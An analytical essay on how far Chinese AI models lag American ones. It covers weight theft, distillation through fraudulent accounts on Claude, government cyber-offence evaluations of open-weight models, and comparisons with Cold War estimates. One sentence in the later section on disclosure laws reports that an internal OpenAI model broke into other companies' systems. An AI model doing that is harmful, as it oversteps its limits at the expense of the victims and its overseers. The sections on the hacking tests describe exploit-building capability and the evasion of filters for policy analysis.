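Copying a model's weights is the fastest way for AI capabilities to spread to a rival. Z.AI, a Chinese developer also called Zhipu, has designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At two bytes each, those weights would fill 6 terabytes, which a one-gigabit internet connection could move in about 13 hours. A thief would then need only chips to run the finished model. The thief could also adapt it, but would struggle to build its successor without the training data, the code and the people who know why the model turned out as it did. Theft would also do the most damage to estimates of a rival's capabilities, because the rival would catch up overnight and outsiders might see no sign of it.

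The main American accusations of 2026 concern a slower method, distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer sends a stronger model many tasks and trains its own model to predict the answers. Originally, the student model learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Companies don't show customers those probabilities, as the researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so a rival using a commercial service gets only the written answers.

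Much of a model's capability can still pass to smaller models that learn from it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) includes results for smaller models that learned from R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions. A smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 and 62.1 per cent. One with only 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but 33.8 per cent in science, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Small models can learn a way of solving problems more easily than a large body of knowledge.

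A rival can learn from a published method both what to try and that it works, and the same kind of knowledge helped Soviet physicists after 1945. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had similar models within months. But a paper rarely includes all the failed attempts and engineering that made a method work. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy what their rivals have found. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a new model with it.

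People who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, but they can't take a data centre. Researchers move between China and the United States in both directions, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay may be one reason, since junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Nobody has a good measure of how much capability spreads through job changes.

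On balance, Epoch AI thinks these routes probably don't make up for the followers' shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation might make up for a several-fold shortage, but published methods and staff moves also help the leaders, who can read their rivals' papers and hire their researchers.

### How long the lag is

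The lag is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other side reaching it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, carefully measured the lag in one field, hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and matched each one to the older closed model with the most similar performance.

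The testers first used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as a model five months older.

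AISI also tested the models in simulated computer networks. One imitates a company with about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the models it had tested through most of 2025.

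That range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was new, so it trailed the frontier there by more than seven months. The US government's testers put V4-Pro eight months behind. AISI puts less weight on the network results because they come from a smaller set of tests and don't show whether a model stalled because of weak hacking skills or weak long-range planning. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

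Broader measures give similar numbers. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have been an average of 4 months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models of all kinds have been an average of 7 months behind American ones since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. The Cold War lags in the table run from the first American test to the first comparable Soviet one.

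| Capability | Leader and follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States 1945, Soviet Union 1949 | 49 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States 1952, Soviet Union 1955 | 37 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States 1968, Soviet Union 1973 | about 60 |
| AI, general ability (Epoch AI) | American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| AI, general ability (Epoch AI) | Closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
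| AI, hacking (AISI) | Closed and open-weight models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AI, hacking (AISI) | Closed and open-weight models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |

The Cold War lags are roughly five to fifteen times as long as the 4 to 7 months that AISI found. The AI figures somewhat understate how far behind the followers are, because the lag is measured between public releases, and an American company may have had the same capability in private for months before anyone outside could test it.

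The Cold War figures also depend on what counts as catching up. In August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It was a cruder design that could not be scaled up in the same way, so most people date the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1955. Anyone who says that a Chinese model has "matched" an American one must also decide what counts as a match.

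### The dispute over distillation

If Chinese developers have kept up mainly by distilling American models, then American companies could extend their lead by protecting their models' outputs. Much of the argument in 2026 was about whether distillation was the main way Chinese developers kept up.

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but it reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic said it traced the traffic using IP addresses and other account data, some of which matched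 the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The largest accusation came in June. Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made in just over six weeks, to the technology company Alibaba in a letter reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop its new Kimi K3 model (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Fable was then Anthropic's strongest publicly available model.

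Two Washington reports followed in the autumn. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technology and national security, totalled Anthropic's figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* at more than 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. It also warned that "convergence does not establish causation", since benchmark scores can't show how much Chinese engineers achieved themselves and how much they copied. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further, finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms were also helping to supply training data.

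The total of 44.8 million comes entirely from Anthropic's records. Anthropic has better evidence than anyone else about who used its models, but it also cites the distillation campaigns to argue for tighter chip controls. Chinese sources provide some separate evidence that the practice is common. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

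None of this shows how much the copying helped. Lambert tried to estimate this from the February figures and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. If each of the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to make a meaningful difference to the later stages of training. (At the same rate, Alibaba would have collected roughly 290 to 720 billion.) But he noted that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, and he doubted that distillation was crucial to Chinese developers' capabilities.

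*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes a stronger case against the American view. The biggest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are useful mainly for getting started. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without that start, and it worked, though less efficiently. American developers pay human experts to write out worked solutions, and the essay suggests that Chinese developers could do the same if they had to. They use American models because it is cheaper. Zyphra also uses American models this way, so the author has first-hand knowledge of the practice and a reason to defend it.

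China's Ministry of Commerce answered on the industry's behalf. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that the interval between American and Chinese releases was too short for distillation to explain the Chinese models. Fudan University in Shanghai published a commentary that treats an earlier White House memorandum on distillation as part of a new round of technology controls.

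Fable 5 came out on about 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about 37 days later. That left little time to collect Fable's answers and train on them, but it could have been possible. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier in K3's training and Fable near the end, but Fable alone is unlikely to account for most of what K3 can do.

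### Whether distilled ability is uneven

In the April 2026 White House memorandum, Kratsios claimed that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks. If so, an analyst who relied on those benchmarks would overestimate China's AI capabilities.

Kimi K3 seemed to fit this description. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, published by The Decoder, reports how it did when British and American government testers tried it on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent and K3 averaged 32.2. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none. K3 did better on AISI's simulated company network. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.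 The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters explain the weakness. They block advanced hacking requests, so anyone training on Claude's answers would collect plenty of good code but very few exploits.

This is a reasonable explanation for K3, but it doesn't seem to hold for every Chinese model. Lebovic (2026) disputed the White House claim in April in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, using the hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. The House committees report that by September an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

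Zhipu could hardly have learned this from Claude's public answers, given the filters and the restrictions on Mythos. Reinforcement learning is a more likely source, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. The committees' example therefore fits poorly with their finding that much of China's progress is extracted. It also suggests that when distillation leaves a model weak at a skill, the weakness may last only until a developer trains for that skill directly.

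### Whether the lag is growing again

Late in 2026 there were several warnings that Chinese developers were falling further behind. People familiar with Z.AI's plans told The Business Times that the company had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its 3-trillion-weight model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. A US Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November and could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

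These are forecasts, and the measurements available in early December didn't yet support them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open-weight model's release and that of the first public closed model with an equal or better score. By this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 64.

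By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag had grown by 29 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model, not because anything had gone wrong in China. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the next release, when it drops.

The measured lag therefore depends heavily on the release schedule. Suppose that Moonshot were the only Chinese developer and that each of its new models arrived 64 days behind the frontier. With six months between releases, the lag would grow from two months to eight and average about five. With a year between releases, it would grow from two months to fourteen and average about eight. In reality, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba fill some of the gaps, but a writer can still make the lag look alarming or reassuring by choosing when to measure it.

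The longer record shows no steady trend either. On Epoch AI's index, in the chart SCSP reproduces, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then rose to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points. The new restrictions may well lengthen the lag in 2027, but Raschka's measurement came too early to show the chip rule's effect, since the rule was two weeks old and a model takes months to train.

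### How an estimate ages

Even if the lag stays the same, the facts in an estimate go out of date as both sides improve. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time of AI "time horizons" at about 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's tasks are largely software tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 4.7 in eight months and about 10 in a year.

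Analysts might estimate on 1 January that the best American model has a time horizon of ten hours and that China is six months behind. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, so the best Chinese model would have a horizon of just over three hours. If both sides kept the same pace, by 1 September the American horizon would be about 47 hours and the Chinese one about 15. An official who read the estimate that day might see that a new Chinese model had beaten the ten-hour figure for the best American model and think China had taken the lead, when it was still six months behind.

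The capability level in this example is wrong by a factor of nearly five, but the lag is still correct, so it makes sense to state a rival's position as a lag with a date attached and to give the level separately. Readers can't reliably update an old level by calculation, because small errors in the growth rate compound. If the true doubling time were five months, eight months of progress would multiply capability by 3 instead of 4.7.

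A model's ranking goes out of date even faster than an estimate of its capability level. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because American companies had released newer models, not because it had got worse.

Fast growth alone does not make estimating impossible. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and 38 in mid-1962, a nearly tenfold increase in a year, which is about the rate METR now reports for AI time horizons. The September 1961 estimate for mid-1963 was still close to correct, because satellite photographs showed launch sites long before they were ready. For AI, the short warning time may make estimating harder than the speed of growth does.

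### What copying did for the Soviet bomb

The secrets of the atomic bomb spread quickly, which the contrast between slow weapons and fast software also leaves out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, before the United States had used one. The first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Historians commonly credit Soviet spies with saving the programme a year or two.

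The Soviet Union spent the remaining years finding uranium, building reactors and making plutonium. Information about the bomb spread about as fast as information about AI does now, but a design alone did not give the Soviet Union a weapon. Stolen model weights, by contrast, are already a working product. A developer who distils a model or reads a paper is in a position closer to that of the Soviet physicists, who knew what to do but still had to build the bomb.

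American analysts didn't know about Fuchs until after the Soviet test, so they estimated Soviet progress as though the programme were working out answers it already had. AI companies have a better chance of noticing when a rival learns from their models, because distillation leaves traces on their own servers. Anthropic spotted MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could see that the campaign targeted coding and the use of software tools. But companies lose this evidence if a rival stops distilling or hides it better.

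Using a technology on a large scale takes even longer. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and had only four launchers nearly four years later. A country that copied a frontier model could run it the same day, but with a tenth of the leader's compute it could do only about a tenth as much work. That would be a serious handicap if it wanted to automate research or give every military headquarters its own staff of AI agents.

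Hacking is an exception, because a few copies of a model may be enough to do harm. In AISI's simulated company network, a full-length run cost about $85 with the Claude models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Anyone who can download GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro can afford to use it. The short lags that AISI measured are therefore most worrying for hacking, the field where it measured them. They are weaker evidence of how soon China could use AI throughout its economy or armed forces.

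### What evidence would settle the question

The restrictions of late 2026 offer a test of how much distillation matters. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American outputs, the models they train without those outputs should be further behind at release, especially in coding and tool use, the main targets of the campaigns Anthropic described. If they depend mainly on their own reinforcement learning, the lag at release should stay near two to four months. The chip rule came into force at almost the same time, which makes the cause of a longer lag harder to identify. However, a shortage of compute should hold back nearly every skill, while a shortage of American outputs should most affect the skills developers were copying.

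A laboratory could measure the effect of training on American models' outputs more cleanly by training two copies of the same model, one with those outputs and one without, and comparing them on a wide range of tasks. Chinese developers may already have done this. An analyst would learn more from their results than from another count of fraudulent accounts.

Forecasts also depend on how much of a rival's progress comes from its own work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. The aim is to work out how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that relied mostly on its own work would keep advancing and catch up, while one that relied on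 American models would soon have little left to copy.

American companies could help correct estimates of China's lag by telling the government when each capability first appeared in a private model. To judge how quickly China can use what it copies, analysts would need to know when a Chinese ministry or military unit first tried a model, when it began to rely on the model, and how much compute it had for that use.

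## Companies as the developers

Companies hold most of the evidence about how fast Chinese AI is improving and who is using it. Unlike a Soviet missile designer, a Chinese AI developer has to win customers, hire engineers who have other offers and persuade investors to cover its losses, which it can't do in complete secrecy.

Commercial development therefore makes a typical developer easier to judge than a Soviet arsenal. It helps less in avoiding surprise, because there are many developers and some of the best publish little about their finances. It also leaves the American government without full knowledge of what American companies have built, a problem its estimators hardly had in the Cold War.

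### What one company's accounts reveal

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.AI in 2019. It became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). To list, it had to publish a prospectus, which gives investors an account of a company's finances, plans and risks. Directors who put false statements in a prospectus can face prosecution.

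In the first half of 2025, Z.AI took in 191 million yuan (about $27 million) and lost 2.36 billion. It spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, including 1.15 billion on computing services, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* adds that it had 2.55 billion yuan in cash at the end of June. That was only slightly more than it had lost in those six months, so anyone reading the accounts could tell it would soon need more money.

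An analyst can turn the computing bill into a rough estimate of compute. At the mid-2025 exchange rate, 1.15 billion yuan was about $160 million. If Z.AI rented its chips for $2 an hour each, it could have run about 18,000 of them continuously for six months, or twice as many at $1 an hour. The bill doesn't show which chips Z.AI used, and any subsidy would make the estimate too low. Even so, the bill is much better evidence than the German wartime photographs that analysts used to work out the floor space of the Bison factory.

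The CIA had to estimate Soviet defence spending itself, by listing the forces it believed existed and pricing each item. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate in roubles, mainly because Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought. Its estimate of the number of weapons hardly changed. No Soviet design bureau published accounts that could have corrected the mistake earlier.

A prospectus also describes a company's plans, whereas analysts of the Soviet programme had no sensor that could detect plans. Z.AI planned to spend 70 per cent of the money from its listing on research and development, according to China Daily (2026), and expected most of its sales to come from businesses, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A company can change its plans, but analysts can start from what it told its investors.

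Listed companies have to keep reporting their results. TMTPost's *智谱：上半年收入9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026) reports that Z.AI's revenue rose fivefold to 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Revenue from the service that lets customers' software use its models rose from about 29 million yuan to 825 million, while revenue from everything else fell. But gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, fell as a share of revenue from about half to about a quarter. Running models for customers was evidently expensive, and it probably used chips that Z.AI could otherwise have used for training.

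Two weeks later, Z.AI announced that it was raising HK$39.3 billion (about 33.5 billion yuan), its second fundraising since July, according to Caixin's *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资* (2026). The sum was about 29 times what it had spent on computing for research in the first half of 2025, so an analyst might have predicted much larger training runs. Yet Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model, and the new American chip rule could delay the model further. The fundraising was good evidence of what the company wanted to do, but not of whether it would get the chips.

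Financial accounts don't measure a model's capability, and a company selling shares has a reason to exaggerate it. When Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, it said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Three weeks later, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test. By contrast, in 1959 the CIA still accepted Khrushchev's boast about mass-producing missiles four months after he made it.

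### Companies that publish no accounts

Investors used to talk about China's "six tigers" of AI, which Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* names as Z.AI, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, Baichuan and StepFun. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day after Z.AI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had just told his staff that private markets were still more efficient for AI start-ups. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, stayed private, so it did not have to publish its accounts.

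Osawa, a journalist at The Information, says the Z.AI and MiniMax filings offer insight into smaller AI companies that have no older, profitable business to support them. Alibaba and ByteDance do have such businesses. Alibaba publishes accounts, but an outsider can't easily separate the cost of training its models from its other computing costs.

Having several developers also makes surprise more likely. Suppose six companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a major breakthrough in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. An analyst could correctly call a breakthrough unlikely at every company and still see one somewhere about every other year. In practice the companies learn from one another, so their chances aren't independent and the figure would be somewhat different.

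DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and was not one of the six tigers. It did not need outside investors, so an analyst who followed Chinese AI by tracking fundraising could easily have paid it too little attention.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. It reported that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Within days, its free app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. On 27 January, the share price of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell nearly 17 per cent.

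Much of the alarm was about cost. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek said that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. It assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Many commentators compared this with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies were spending on AI, and concluded that DeepSeek had matched them for almost nothing.

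The two figures covered different things. DeepSeek said in the same report that its figure covered only V3's official training run, not its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, the purchase price of the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that further training at $294,000. Z.AI's accounts give some idea of how much a training-run figure can leave out. Over six months, Z.AI's spending on computing for research and development was nearly 30 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million. They are different companies, so this isn't an estimate of DeepSeek's budget, but a developer clearly needs much more money than one successful run costs.

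Still, an analyst who dismissed DeepSeek's cost figure as propaganda would have missed a real advance. Meta had reported using 30.8 million chip-hours, on more powerful chips, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. V3 matched or beat that model on most benchmarks and took about one-eleventh as many chip-hours.

Plenty of evidence about DeepSeek was already public. The Cipher Brief column says Chinese media had been publishing glowing profiles of the company since 2023, covering its ambition to build AGI and its "massive" office of 1,950 square metres. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about its work several times. The column also suggests that analysts following Chinese policy should have been watching Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, which offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year in vouchers for compute.

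Some of these clues seem more useful in hindsight than they would have at the time. An office of that size is not unusual for a technology company, and the vouchers would have led an analyst to a city full of AI companies, including Alibaba. DeepSeek's own releases were stronger evidence. In May 2024 it priced an earlier model so low that larger Chinese companies cut their prices. The $5.6 million figure had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell.

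Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised. Yet some Pentagon employees had reportedly been using DeepSeek's chatbot since the autumn of 2024. In interviews with The Cipher Brief, Chip Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project guessed that the intelligence agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. He said he had not seen their current reporting and was judging from how markets and policymakers reacted. His organisation campaigns for more intelligence work on foreign technology, so it had some interest in calling this a failure.

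Public shock is weak evidence of an intelligence failure, as the reaction to Sputnik showed. In 2025, the agencies may have missed DeepSeek, known about it without realising how much it would matter, or written a warning that officials never read. Any of these would have produced the same public surprise. Historians know how badly the CIA misjudged the first Soviet atomic bomb because the government eventually declassified the estimates, but it has not done so for DeepSeek.

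In the same interviews, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, suggested another reason for the surprise. She said many people in the national security community still thought that China stole technology and did not invent it. If analysts shared that belief, they had less reason to read DeepSeek's papers closely. The CIA had made a similar mistake about Soviet uranium, but evidence about DeepSeek was much easier to get.

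### Where the company ends and the state begins

Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, told The Cipher Brief that "China is in charge" of DeepSeek. He cited a law that requires Chinese businesses to give the state whatever intelligence support it asks for. Ewbank said, more cautiously, that DeepSeek would have no choice but to pass its data to the government if asked. She did not assert that it was passing on all its data.

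An estimator needs to distinguish those two claims. If Ewbank is right, the Chinese state can probably obtain any model a Chinese company makes, but officials may not have chosen what the company would build, or even known how good it was before it came out. A government that only has the right to ask for a model may also take months to find a use for it.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe closer ties between China's leading developers and the state. They report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help these developers sustain heavy losses. An annex to their report covers Z.AI and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Z.AI is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The committees' Republican chairmen want to reduce American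 use of Chinese models, so they have reason to emphasise such ties, but subsidies and state shareholdings are fairly easy to check.

Z.AI's route to the stock market fits less well with the idea of a single state programme. In April 2025 it began preparing to list in Shanghai. When the Chinese securities regulator gave it no feedback, it went to Hong Kong instead, according to Caixin Global. A government treating Z.AI as a national weapons laboratory would presumably not have left it waiting. The case suggests that different parts of the Chinese state want different things, and that a company can receive state money without being a priority for every official it deals with.

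The relationship could also become closer. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing restricted access, analysts would lose some of their best evidence just as the developers became more like Soviet design bureaus.

### The Soviet Union had competing developers too

The Soviet weapons programme was less unified than it can seem. Sergei Korolev's design bureau built the SS-6, but the missile that largely replaced it, the SS-7, came from a rival bureau under Mikhail Yangel. Korolev preferred supercooled liquid oxygen, while Yangel used propellants that could stay in the missile for longer. In the late 1960s Yangel and another rival, Vladimir Chelomei, proposed competing ICBMs for much the same job. Soviet leaders deployed both in the mid-1970s, as the SS-17 and the SS-19.

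An American analyst who assumed that Soviet forces followed a single rational plan would have looked for a military reason to build two such missiles. The Soviets built both partly because each designer had powerful friends. Analysts of Chinese AI could make the same mistake by treating several competing model releases as steps in a national strategy.

Civilian and military work were also hard to tell apart. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, despite its name, made nuclear weapons. The Uralvagonzavod factory in the Urals made both railway wagons and tanks. Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, developed biological weapons, and Western governments understood the scale of its work only after one of its institute directors defected in 1989.

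The Cold War also had competing developers and civilian cover, but a Soviet designer needed the state's permission and money to deploy anything, and he had to fly his missile from a test range that American sensors were watching. Korolev and Yangel could compete for years without adding an operational missile to the force. Moonshot, by contrast, can release a new model to foreign users whenever it chooses, and outsiders may see nothing until it does.

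### Agencies built to watch armed forces

American intelligence agencies have long experience tracking missile tests and military units, but much less judging start-ups. According to The Cipher Brief, they still devoted most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats when DeepSeek appeared. Usher thought this was part of a pattern. In 2023, the Chinese company Huawei had startled American officials with the quality of its new smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, which it released while the US commerce secretary was visiting China.

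The agencies have since paid more attention to AI. Their annual threat assessment of March 2026 gave it far more prominence than the previous two had, and called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment treated AI mainly as something that affects every other threat. That is reasonable in a general survey, but someone still has to follow particular companies closely enough to notice the next DeepSeek.

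American companies could help check a rival's claims, as missile contractors helped the CIA in 1960. According to the Cipher Brief column, intelligence analysts must now clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting American companies directly, because the agencies treat such contact as intelligence collection. The column calls for loosening those limits. Rules on collecting information about Americans exist for a good reason, since Congress found in the 1970s that the CIA had been spying on them. But asking an engineer to check a Chinese company's claims is very different from monitoring the engineer, and the rules could reflect that.

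### What Washington knows about American models

During the Cold War, the American government bought, tested and deployed its own missiles, so the uncertainty in a comparison was nearly all on the Soviet side. With AI, the uncertainty is on both sides. If the best Chinese model matches an American model released seven months ago, China appears to be seven months behind. But if an American company has an unreleased model four months ahead of anything on the market, the true lag is eleven months, and an official who doesn't know about that model can't work that out.

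American law does little to close this gap. In the IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found almost no federal or state requirement to disclose how much better a company's internal models are than its public ones. The government used emergency powers to gather information from frontier developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never finalised it. California and New York require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but neither state's law would have obliged OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had broken into other companies' systems. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about their internal capabilities, but don't recommend making this mandatory.

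Since June 2026, the government has relied mainly on a voluntary system. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June told several agencies, including the NSA, to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. Companies with sufficiently capable models may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that an earlier draft proposed 90 days. The order also rules out any power to license models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

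Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA wants access to every model, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the standard for how capable a model must be and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes, and proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments.

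The US government gets more access to American models than the public does. For its July report, CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and two other American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. However, it had to use those models through a cloud service. In that respect it had fuller access to GLM-5.2, a Chinese company's best model, which it downloaded and ran on its own servers.

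Access has also been uneven, and a government that depends on companies' goodwill can have access to one model but not the next. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the White House had still not given the agency clear instructions for using it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Britain's AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models that September.

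In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a group of campaign organisations asked for mandatory, independent testing and wrote that "neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. They were right about the public, but a few officials at CAISI and the NSA know considerably more than the legislators do. What those officials know may not reach the analysts who compare American and Chinese AI.

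By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would go further (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
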